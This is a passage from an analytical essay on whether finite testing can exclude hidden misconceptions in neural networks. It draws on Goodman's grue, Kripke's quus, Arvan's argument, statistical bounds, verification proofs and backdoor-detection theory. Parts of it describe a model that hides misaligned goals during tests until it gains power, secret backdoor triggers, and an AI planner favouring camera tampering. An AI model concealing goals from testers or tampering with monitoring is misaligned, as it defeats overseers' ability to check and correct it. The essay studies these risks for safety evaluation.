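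These results are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a law it can reuse, but weaker evidence that the orbit model relies on a spurious feature. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet followed a simple Kepler orbit. A model can continue such an orbit correctly from its geometry, without computing any force. That is a misconception only if the intended rule covers tasks that depend on the force, as well as predicting positions.

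The fine-tuning could also be the problem, since a small dataset may not bring out something that the model represents in an inconvenient form. Vafa and colleagues found that models that scored better on their probe also performed better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the state, so the scores have practical value either way. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the same problem, notes that the forces did not emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and tries to explain why.

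## The argument that no finite evidence can exclude a subtle misconception

M5 passes every test that doesn't combine the marker R with a conflict between the cues. A tester who learns about R can add that combination to the test set, but the model might have another exception that depends on something else. Some philosophers think this problem is unavoidable, because no finite evidence of any kind can rule out a misconception that nobody has yet triggered.

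### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. All evidence about a model is finite. Testers run it on finitely many inputs and carry out finitely many interventions.
2. For any finite set of tests, some rule agrees with the intended rule on every test and differs from it elsewhere.
3. The model could have learned such a rule.
4. Nothing besides the tests entitles us to prefer the intended rule.
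5. So finite evidence cannot exclude the misconception.

Philosophers call the situation in premise 2 *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an early example from Descartes, who noted that his experiences would be the same if an evil demon caused them. It also arises in ordinary laboratories. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that a scientist can make a theory fit any data by supposing that a device malfunctioned on a particular day.

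Premise 2 is false if the tester can try every input. The toy models have only eight inputs, so six tests beyond the original data leave one possible rule. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of length 1,000. That number is finite, but nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of two rules that fit the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines his invented word *grue* as applying to anything that is either green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t.

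Suppose t is midnight tonight. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they can't both be true of the first new emerald someone examines tomorrow, because if it is green, it isn't grue.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time.

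The same construction works for the toy models. Let G be X when R is 0 and Z when R is 1, and let B be Z when R is 0 and X when R is 1.

| Model | Rule in terms of X and Z | Rule in terms of G and B |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | output X | output G if R = 0, and B if R = 1 |
| M5 | output X if R = 0, and Z if R = 1 | output G |

In the new vocabulary, the correct model has the exception and M5 looks simple.

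Goodman concluded that we can't tell from a hypothesis's form whether its instances support it. His solution was that we prefer "green" because people have used it in many more past predictions, so it is better *entrenched*. This describes how people choose their words, and it gives no reason to expect a network trained on X-rays to generalize the same way.

### Quus

Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about rules in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply it to language models. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Define a function called *quus*:

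x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, but 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a person's past use of "plus" shows that they meant addition and not quus.

Goodman's puzzle is about which predictions our evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule a person was following, even if we knew everything about their past.

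Barman and colleagues found that models trained on sums up to a certain length were almost perfect at that length, but their accuracy collapsed on longer sums. They also examined six remedies from earlier work. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. This supports premise 3, because the models had learned something that matched addition on familiar inputs but not elsewhere.

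However, Barman and colleagues also claim, mistakenly, that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. The puzzle doesn't imply that a model will fail, because it applies just as well to a child who has practised only small sums and then adds large numbers correctly. The models' misconception also isn't subtle, since a few longer sums reveal it.

They consider whether theories of "learning in the limit" could answer Kripke, and conclude that they can't. Suppose, for example, that a learner must identify a rule that is either addition or a version of quus with some cut-off. The learner guesses "addition" until a sum contradicts it, and then switches to the version of quus that fits. If the examples eventually cover every pair of numbers, this learner will settle on the right rule. But if the right rule is addition, the learner can never rule out a cut-off higher than the numbers it has seen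 so far.

### Arvan's argument about language models

In a paper in *AI & Society*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan used both puzzles to argue against AI safety testing. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025) explains the argument to general readers by comparing two rules. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the data from before that date. Arvan concludes that no research could show which rule a model had learned until it was too late.

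Arvan makes the same objection to research on models' internals, because its evidence also comes from a tiny share of the situations a model could face. For instance, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would behave if it did. He calls alignment, the attempt to guide AI behaviour by human values, "a fool's errand". The journal paper makes the stronger claim that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

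Arvan's date has passed, but a sceptic can choose a later one. The example has a more serious problem, which is that a trained model is a fixed function of its input and has no clock of its own. If the date reaches the model only as text in its prompt, a tester in 2025 could have typed "January 1, 2026" and observed the model's response.

Whether a thing is grue depends on when someone examines it, whereas the result of quus depends only on the input numbers. A fixed model can follow a grue-like rule only if something in its input reveals the time, which makes the rule more like quus. Testers can therefore check more than Arvan allows. But they still have to guess which property of the input matters, and they would find it much harder to imitate real power over humanity in a test than to imitate a date.

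### Interventions are a finite sample too

Causal evidence can exclude many rules that observational evidence can't. For example, changing Z while holding X fixed excludes M2 and M4. But each intervention is just one more test, and we can run only finitely many.

If an experimenter runs M5 only on inputs with R = 0, even swapping its activations between those runs in every possible way will not reveal the exception.

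The experimenter could also set activations by hand. M5 has three, each 0 or 1, so there are only eight combinations, and two of them expose the exception. With 100 such activations there would be about 10³⁰ combinations. Real networks have far more activations, each with many possible values, so interventions inside a large model can't be exhaustive either.

### A counterfactual answer to grue

Some philosophers think counterfactuals can separate green from grue. To simplify, let "grue" mean green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Take an emerald that someone has observed. If nobody had observed it, it would still have been green, but not grue. In 1975, Frank Jackson argued that knowing this is what stops us from extending "grue" to unobserved emeralds. Samir Okasha later argued that believing such counterfactuals is enough, and Peter Godfrey-Smith that their being true is enough.

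In *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (dialectica, 2021), Jared Warren defends this approach against one major objection. The objection is that someone who prefers "grue" can assert the opposite counterfactual, that if nobody had observed this emerald, it would have been blue and therefore still grue. Neither side seems to have an argument that the other must accept.

Adina Roskies asks how we know that our counterfactual is the true one. Warren replies that the two sides disagree about physics, because the other side thinks that a stone's colour depends on whether anyone has looked at it. Our long history of observing the world and finding the best explanations for what we see gives us good reasons to reject this. He thinks it is fair to use that background knowledge when judging a newly invented word.

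In Christopher Dorst's version, both sides agree about the physical facts. On the standard account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Dorst argues that someone who speaks in terms of grue would judge similarity differently, and would say that a world where the unobserved emerald is blue is more like ours than one where it is green.

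Warren responds that this person no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", so the two sides aren't really disagreeing. The new way of speaking also causes practical problems. If "grue" depends on whether someone observed a thing before 2020, its defender will infer that an emerald first observed in 2020 is blue, then see that it is green. Moving the date to 2021 would only delay the same mistake by a year.

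Warren successfully answers the charge that the counterfactual approach assumes its conclusion. But his reply to Roskies works only if we can recognise the best explanation, and Scorzato argues that the puzzle returns here, because we must already have decided which theories are acceptable before we can say what would have happened. Warren accepts that our background knowledge needs its own explanation and that counterfactual approaches may fail for other reasons.

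Counterfactuals about a fixed model are easier to defend than counterfactuals about emeralds. We can't find out what colour an observed emerald would have been if nobody had observed it. But we know from how computers work that a model given the same input and the same random numbers would have produced the same output if nobody had recorded it. A fixed model's output therefore can't depend on observation itself, only on signs of observation in the input.

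This doesn't help with M5, because the tester still has to think of the marker before asking what the output would have been with it.

### The weights determine every output

Premise 2 looks weaker if the evidence includes the model's weights. They are a finite list of numbers, but together with the program that runs them, they determine the output for every possible input. In this sense, finite evidence does exclude every misconception the model doesn't have.

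M5's rule, for instance, is "output X, except output Z when R is 1". A reader learns about the exception from the rule, without running the model on any input with the marker.

The weights also provide a partial answer to Kripke's challenge, because they determine what a model would output for "68 + 57". Barman and colleagues object to a similar appeal to dispositions by asking how we know that a disposition is for plus and not quus. That question is about our knowledge, and there is a fact about what the model would output whether or not we can answer it. The weights don't determine which rule the model *should* follow, because that depends on which rule was intended. Kripke's own answer was that the correct way to continue a rule is the one a community upholds when it corrects its members.

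Warren makes a related point about quus. We can say that a person means addition because they follow the steps of addition. To add 68 and 57, they add 8 and 7, write 5, carry 1, and then add 6, 5 and 1. No step checks whether a number is at least 57. The sceptic can rename these steps "the quaddition algorithm", but the person still does the same thing. Similarly, evidence about a network's internal steps is evidence about what the network does, whatever we call it, although several algorithms can match the same network.

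Nobody can read a large model's weights the way we can read the rule for M5. The weights contain the information, but extracting it may take more computation or understanding than anyone has. This is a serious practical problem, but it is different from the one Arvan describes. He treats all research on a model's internals as a sample of situations. That is a fair description of activation patching, but a mathematical proof from the weights can cover a whole range of inputs.

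### What training makes likely

Premise 3 is hard to deny. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions. However, a network with 1.75 trillion weights, Arvan's estimate for ChatGPT, and 16 bits per weight has at most 2 to the power of 28 trillion possible settings. It can therefore learn only a finite number of rules, but that number is large enough for the premise to hold.

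Some models also learn hidden exceptions without anyone putting them there, as eighteen of Li and colleagues' bracket models did.

Premise 4 is much weaker, because we know something about which rules training favours. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that what large networks learn depends less on hard limits on what they can represent than on many "soft constraints", which make some rules more likely than others. One such constraint may be a bias towards simple rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof that an unusually large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Randomly chosen weights would therefore favour these simpler functions.

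Scorzato points out a problem with appealing to simplicity. A scientist can define a new symbol, Ξ, so that a whole theory reduces to the equation Ξ = 0. Every theory then looks equally simple. He proposes counting a theory's complexity only in terms of quantities people can measure directly. He argues that for most real theories, nobody could measure Ξ directly and report it as a single value with an ordinary margin of error.

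Engineers have already chosen a neural network's language by choosing its inputs. The toy models receive X, Z and R, not G and B. M1 can copy a single input, while M5 must check R and then select X or Z, even if we call its rule "output G". Simplicity for a network therefore depends partly on the network and its training, and researchers can study it by experiment.

However, a preference for simplicity doesn't always favour the intended rule. M2 is as simple as M1, since it also copies one input. In medical images, a hospital's label may be much easier to detect than the signs of disease. Simplicity therefore gives us a reason to doubt that a model has learned an arbitrary exception like M5's, but not that it has learned a shortcut.

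### Gravity, bridges and people

If the argument were sound, it would apply to much more than AI. All our evidence about gravity is consistent with its stopping next year or in any later year. There is one such hypothesis for every future year, and only one hypothesis in which gravity never stops. An engineer's tests of a bridge are consistent with the bridge collapsing under the next truck, and a person's lifetime of honesty is consistent with a plan to steal tomorrow. We can't exclude these possibilities with certainty, but we are right to rely on gravity, most bridges and many people.

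A defender of the argument can reply that these cases differ from AI. Simple laws have worked very well in physics, while training can have complicated effects that nobody intended. Engineers understand why steel that holds one load will hold a slightly smaller one. We also know a lot about people in general, and we keep correcting them. Barman and colleagues stress that a speaker answers to an ongoing practice, whereas a model under test is judged only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

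These are reasonable grounds for trusting gravity more than a language model. But they all appeal to something other than agreement with past tests, so accepting them means rejecting premise 4. The question is then how much we know about a particular kind of system. We may not know enough about language models, but a general argument about finite evidence can't establish that.

### Certainty and probability

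The conclusion that finite evidence cannot "exclude" a misconception could mean that the evidence never makes the misconception logically impossible, which is true if the evidence consists only of tests. It could also mean that the evidence never makes the misconception improbable, but that doesn't follow from the argument.

The *AI & Society* paper's conclusion requires the stronger meaning, which the paper argues for by counting rules. For every aligned rule that fits the data, infinitely many misaligned rules also fit, and the paper concludes that misalignment is therefore far more probable. This would follow only if the rules were about equally probable. Suppose the chance that a model has an exception that first takes effect n years from now is 0.001 × (1/2)ⁿ. There are infinitely many possible exceptions, one for each year, but their total probability is 0.001.

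Counting the rules that fit the data also leads to bad predictions. If all 64 rules that fit the toy data were equally probable, the chance of a correct output on any new input would be one half. By the same reasoning, trained networks should do no better than guessing on new inputs. But even Zech and colleagues' flawed pneumonia network did much better than guessing on patients from Indiana, so training doesn't pick at random from all the rules that fit.

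The argument is right that there is a limit to what passing tests can show. Suppose we think M1 is a thousand times more probable than M5, and we then test the model on a million inputs without the marker. It gets them all right. M1 and M5 would both do this, so M1 is still a thousand times more probable. Our confidence that the model isn't M5 comes entirely from what we knew before the tests. A single input with the marker and conflicting cues would settle the question.

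Random tests are more useful against misconceptions that cause frequent errors, and they can put a numerical limit on how often a model errs. But Scorzato warns against relying on probability alone. No fixed threshold for accepting theories would work, because it would have to be below 10⁻¹⁰ to protect our best theories from a crazy rival that got some predictions right by luck, and at least 1/3 to allow many choices that scientists rightly make. We also need a view of which hypotheses are plausible to begin with, and for a learned model that view should come from studying what training produces.

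### Whether language models are a special case

Arvan gives two main reasons why language models are especially hard to trust, and one is their scale. They have an enormous number of parameters and could face an unlimited variety of situations, so exhaustive testing is impossible. But this is a weak reason for treating them as a special case. A device that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test, and people also face an unlimited variety of situations.

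Arvan's better reason is that language models can reason strategically. He writes that they can detect when people are testing them, and that a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide those goals until it had enough power to act on them. Gravity and bridges don't behave differently during tests. If a model does, its test results are a biased sample, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the bias.

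The effect could be large. Suppose M5's marker is no longer rare, and R is 1 whenever the input shows no sign of a test. M5 would still pass every test, but it would be wrong on about half of its inputs outside testing if nearly all of them lacked such signs.

Strategic behaviour is therefore a good reason to be more careful with language models than with bridges. However, the number of rules that fit the data doesn't imply that a model will behave strategically. The model would need to have a misaligned goal, recognise tests and hide the goal during them, and whether a given model does this is an empirical question. Most of Arvan's examples of misbehaviour don't involve such concealment. Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened a philosophy professor, and Google's Gemini told a user to die. These incidents show that developers had missed some harmful behaviour, but neither chatbot was hiding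 a goal until it gained power.

Testers can also make concealment harder by replaying real conversations and tasks. A fixed model can detect a test only from its input, and replayed inputs contain the same signs as ordinary use. Replay doesn't work for a situation that has never happened, such as a model's first chance to take control of critical infrastructure. Arvan is right that tests of such situations must rely on simulations, and that a model might detect the difference.

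He proposes that we manage AI as we manage people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour. Some of this makes sense even if we can't predict what a model will do, because catching misbehaviour quickly can limit the damage. But deterrence depends on predicting that the model will respond to incentives, and the same past behaviour also fits the hypothesis that it will respond only until they no longer matter. If finite evidence could never support a prediction about a language model, it couldn't support the prediction that punishment would deter the model from misbehaving.

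## What finite evidence can bound

With an added assumption, finite evidence can put a bound on a model's error rate, show which variables affect its output, or even identify its output on every input. How much we can conclude depends heavily on the assumption.

### Random tests with no failures

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from the conditions in which people will use a model, and the model gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

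(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independently drawn test inputs produce no failures is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The limit is 0.3% after a thousand tests and 0.0003% after a million. The calculation works for any model, however many inputs are possible.

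A million tests have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of missing a one-in-a-million failure, and it takes three million tests to bring that chance down to 5%. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that samples its answers. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an output with probability μ turns up about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and notes that such outputs will almost certainly occur eventually if enough people use a model. A model that fails once in a million requests would fail about a thousand times in a billion requests.

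The limit also requires someone to recognise each failure, which is expensive if every test needs a radiologist. The tests must be fresh too, because a developer who repairs the model after each failure and reuses the same inputs can reach a perfect score that guarantees nothing about new inputs.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the tests resemble later use. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did worse on patients in Indiana than on new patients from the two hospitals where it was trained. Testing it on more patients from those two hospitals would have measured its performance there more precisely, but would not have shown that it would do worse in Indiana.

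### Short rules that fit many examples

Training examples don't count as fresh tests, since training selects a model because it fits them. The *Occam bound* accounts for this by counting the rules that training could have selected.

There are at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules that take 1,000 bits to write down. A rule with an error rate of at least ε fits m random examples with a probability of at most e⁻ᵋᵐ. The chance that any such bad rule fits them all is therefore at most

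2¹⁰⁰⁰ · e⁻ᵋᵐ.

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = (1000 ln 2 + ln 20)/m.

For a million examples, ε is just under 0.0007, so with 95% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule that fits them all is wrong on fewer than 7 in 10,000 new examples from the same distribution.

To cover rules of every length, one can give each rule a share of the 5% that halves with every extra bit of length. This amounts to a prior that favours short rules, but the bound holds even if short rules are no more likely to be true. It only requires fixing the language for writing the rules before seeing the data, so one cannot define a new word afterwards to make M5's rule short.

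The bound is weak for large networks. At the 28 trillion bits implied by Arvan's estimate of ChatGPT's size, it stays above 100% until the model has fitted about 19 trillion examples without error. A useful bound would need a much shorter description of what the network does. Fresh tests are far more informative where they are available, since a million of them give a bound of 0.0003%.

### Experiments on a known list of variables

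An experimenter who already knows which variables might matter can set them directly, rather than waiting for a rare condition to turn up in random tests. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed to identify the causal graph of N variables, which shows the direct effects among them.

If each experiment randomises one of N variables, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the figure falls to log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. For 1,000 variables, that is 10 experiments instead of 999.

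Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. To find out whether A affects B, an experimenter has to randomise A but not B. If B doesn't respond, B might still affect A, so a further experiment must randomise either only B or neither variable. Randomising both gives no information about the pair.

Eight variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises only one of the two. A fourth and final experiment randomises nothing.

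Limiting how many variables can be randomised at once increases the number of experiments needed. With 1,024 variables and at most 32 randomised at a time, the formula gives 111 experiments instead of 11. Eberhardt and colleagues count experiments, not runs, and assume that each experiment provides enough data to show exactly which variables are independent. They also assume that there are no feedback loops, that there is no selection bias, and that no unmeasured variable affects two or more of the measured ones.

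That last assumption fails if the list is incomplete. In one example from Eberhardt and colleagues, A affects B, B affects C, and there is also a hidden variable. Randomising A shows that it affects both B and C, but not whether it affects C directly. Randomising B next settles this, but if the experimenter randomises C instead, a third experiment is needed, one more than the formula for three variables allows. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables would always be enough to find the relations among the listed variables despite hidden ones.

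An unlisted variable causes more trouble if it determines which causal graph applies. Eberhardt and colleagues exclude samples that mix systems with different causal graphs, and they treat such a mixture as a hidden variable whose value selects the graph. M5 is such a mixture, with R as the hidden variable. If R isn't on the list and stays at 0, the experiments will correctly identify the graph that holds when R is 0 but miss the other one. The formula is useful only if we know which variables to count, just as the rule that environments must outnumber spurious features is useful only if we know which features to count.

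### Proofs that cover every input

In 1994, a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong. The chip looked up each digit of the answer in a table, and five entries were missing. Intel estimated that the flaw affected about one random division in nine billion, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Chip makers then used computer-checked proofs more, and AMD commissioned one for its K5 processor's division program.

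Such a proof can cover every pair of numbers because division repeats the same step. After each step,

dividend = quotient so far × divisor + remainder.

The proof shows that if this equation holds and the remainder lies within a certain range before a step, both are still true afterwards. The next digit depends only on the leading bits of the remainder and divisor, so there are few cases to check even though there are vastly many pairs of numbers. If a table entry is missing, the remainder leaves its range in one of these cases.

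Doing the same for a neural network requires finding a structure that lets one argument cover many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These models have about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all.

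Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. They used these findings to write shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Computation needed, in operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
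| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof uses a theorem that if a network of this type is right on certain simplified versions of an input, which contain at most three different numbers, it is right on the input itself. The proof therefore takes about one four-millionth of the computation needed to run the model on every input.

The proof that takes the least compute treats parts of the calculation separately and assumes the worst case for each, even when those worst cases can't occur together. The resulting overestimates accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices individually, the worst-case error for the product of those matrices was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They expect this to be a serious problem in larger networks.

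A guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy still allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the model could in principle handle all of those by a different rule. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is such a definition, but nobody has written one for pneumonia in terms of pixels.

### How large a model the proofs reach

Gross and colleagues had to devise their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The method gave informative bounds for single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, but the errors were too large for any informative bound on the whole model.

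*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) covered every input of a much smaller model, which had about 8,000 parameters and chose the closing quotation mark or bracket to match an opening one. An automatic solver proved that the circuits for the two tasks agreed with a simple program on all 128 inputs for each task. As Somani acknowledges, testing every input would also establish this. The solver also proved that the answer stays the same under all of the infinitely many small changes that could be made to the final activations.

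Somani also verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only on a list of 1,280 prompts. To do this, he removed a standard operation from the network, replaced attention heads with short programs and then adjusted the result. The proof therefore applies to the rebuilt circuit, not the original model. The solver also found a counterexample outside the list.

Other researchers prove claims about all inputs near a chosen one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) found circuits in image classifiers that provably stay close to the full network for every small change to a given image. Circuits they found by sampling diverged from the network under even tiny changes. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far sparse autoencoders and similar tools could depart from GPT-2 and other small language models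 when synonyms replace words in a sentence. They had to treat each layer separately because current verifiers can't handle the full model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) followed attention mechanisms through multiple layers, but at most four, in an artificial transformer.

A small region around a chosen input contains infinitely many inputs. A proof about that region can rule out an exception triggered by a slightly darker pixel, but it gives no information about kinds of image missing from the chosen inputs.

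Most of this work is from 2026, so these limits may change quickly. In August, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described both proofs of accuracy and provable circuits as limited to small models. The software that runs a network can also differ from the network's mathematical definition. *TorchLean* (2026) tries to close this gap by using one definition of the network for both, inside the proof assistant Lean.

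### Estimates from the weights

If worst-case allowances make proofs useless, we can instead estimate what typically happens. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how often a network produces a rare output without running it on any inputs. They start from a formula for the distribution of inputs. At each layer, they use the weights to compute the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and some finer details of their distribution, then pass this summary to the next layer.

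The test used simple networks with random weights and 256 units per layer, and the rare event was an output above a threshold. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Random sampling with the same amount of computation would miss such an event about 99% of the time.

This advantage over testing applies only to untrained networks, because training gives the weights a structure that the method doesn't take into account. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with 432 parameters and says that matching the accuracy of random sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. In August 2026, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* still presented this as a goal for tiny models. The method also requires someone to specify the event in advance, such as "output above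 3" or "the diagnosis is wrong".

### Recognising an exception when it occurs

A tester has to find an input that triggers an exception. Someone who monitors a model in use has an advantage, because the input arrives by itself and the monitor only has to notice that something is wrong. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, work out when this is possible. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that alters its output on a secret trigger. They define a game:

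1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a rule f from some class of rules.
2. Chance picks a trigger from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second rule f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which. The defender can see the full description of the rule.

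The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For the 256 possible rules on three binary properties, d is 8. With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to dε, up to the 50% that guessing would give. Detection is therefore reliable when the exception affects far fewer than one input in d.

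The defender wins by learning the rule again. The defender runs the suspect rule on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, uses the results to predict its output on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender raises an alarm. This works because most samples don't contain the exception, so most of the relearned rules don't include it. A rarer exception is easier to recognise this way, even though it is harder to find by testing. If d is 1,000 and the exception affects one input in a million, the constants in the proof give a failure probability of at most about 1.5%.

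Relearning can take an impractical amount of time. Christiano and colleagues prove that if there is an efficient way to learn a class of rules from examples, there is also an efficient way to detect backdoors in those rules. The reverse doesn't hold in general, so detection can be easier than learning. For example, a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, a defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input, because an exception for rare inputs requires an unusually long series. But cryptographic results show that some hidden deviations are impossible to find efficiently, even with a complete description of the model.

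The positive results assume that the trigger is chosen at random, but in a trained model it depends on the network's design and data, as Christiano and colleagues point out. They also doubt that relearning would help much there, because a similar learning process produced the misconception. Large networks pose another difficulty, because a neural network's VC dimension is typically at least about its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the theorem therefore covers only exceptions much rarer than one in a billion.

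### Two mechanisms behind one output

A monitor could instead check how the model reached its output. Suppose two clearly different mechanisms can produce the same output. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether there is always an efficient way to tell which one produced it on a given input. Christiano and colleagues did their work on backdoors at the same centre.

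Its hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, but so do some other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, whose prime factors are 3, 11 and 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, or 561 − 1.

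A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors. Someone who knew only the test might take "passes" to mean "prime". If they then searched for a number with another property that is rare among primes, they could end up with a Carmichael number. The Alignment Research Center is concerned about a similar confusion in AI systems that plan. A system may predict that cameras will show people who are safe, either because they will be safe or because someone will have tampered with the cameras.

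For primes, the Rabin–Miller test is an efficient check that uses the intermediate steps of the Fermat test's calculation. If n is prime, a number's square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n only if the number itself leaves 1 or −1. For n = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves 1 but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 561 can't be prime. However, mathematicians found this better test only in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to derive it from the Fermat test.

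In the article, the researcher knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked a known efficient test to tell them apart. He considered this weak evidence, partly because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search properly for counterexamples. He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering, so the question is far from settled.

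### What the results give for M5

Suppose again that X and Z vary independently in ordinary use and that R is 1 on one input in a million. M5 then errs on one input in two million.

A million random tests from ordinary use would miss the error 61% of the time, and a tester would need about six million for a 95% chance of finding it. If M5 passes the million tests, the tester can conclude that its failure rate is below three in a million, which is true.

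The Occam bound is just as compatible with M5. If M5's rule takes 100 bits to write down and fits a million examples from ordinary use, its error rate should be below 0.00007, and it is. The bound no longer applies if people later start using the model where the marker is common. For example, if R equals 1 on half of all inputs, M5 would be wrong a quarter of the time.

That is also why experiments work so well once R is on the list. A fixed model's inputs affect its output, but its output never affects them, so one experiment that randomises X, Z and R together is enough. M5 then errs on one input in four, and 11 random inputs have a 96% chance of revealing at least one error.

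The theorem about backdoors gives no assurance for M5, because a trigger picked at random would almost never have the marker. The relearning strategy would draw batches of about 400,000 inputs, and two-thirds of the batches would contain no input with R = 1. A learner that allows all 256 rules would then have no basis for predicting the output when the marker appears. A learner that is biased toward simple rules would probably predict X, disagree with M5 and raise an alarm.

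M5's two mechanisms are easy to tell apart because the activation that stores R shows whether the output comes from X or Z. A monitor that flags any activation outside its usual range would stop M5 the first time the marker appeared, even if no one knew what the marker meant. It would also stop a harmless model that stored R but never used it.

A proof of average accuracy would exclude M5 only if it guaranteed more than 99.99995%. A proof about small regions around the two inputs in the data would not cover inputs where R = 1. But M5's rule is short enough to check in full, and a proof covering every input would fail on exactly two, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).
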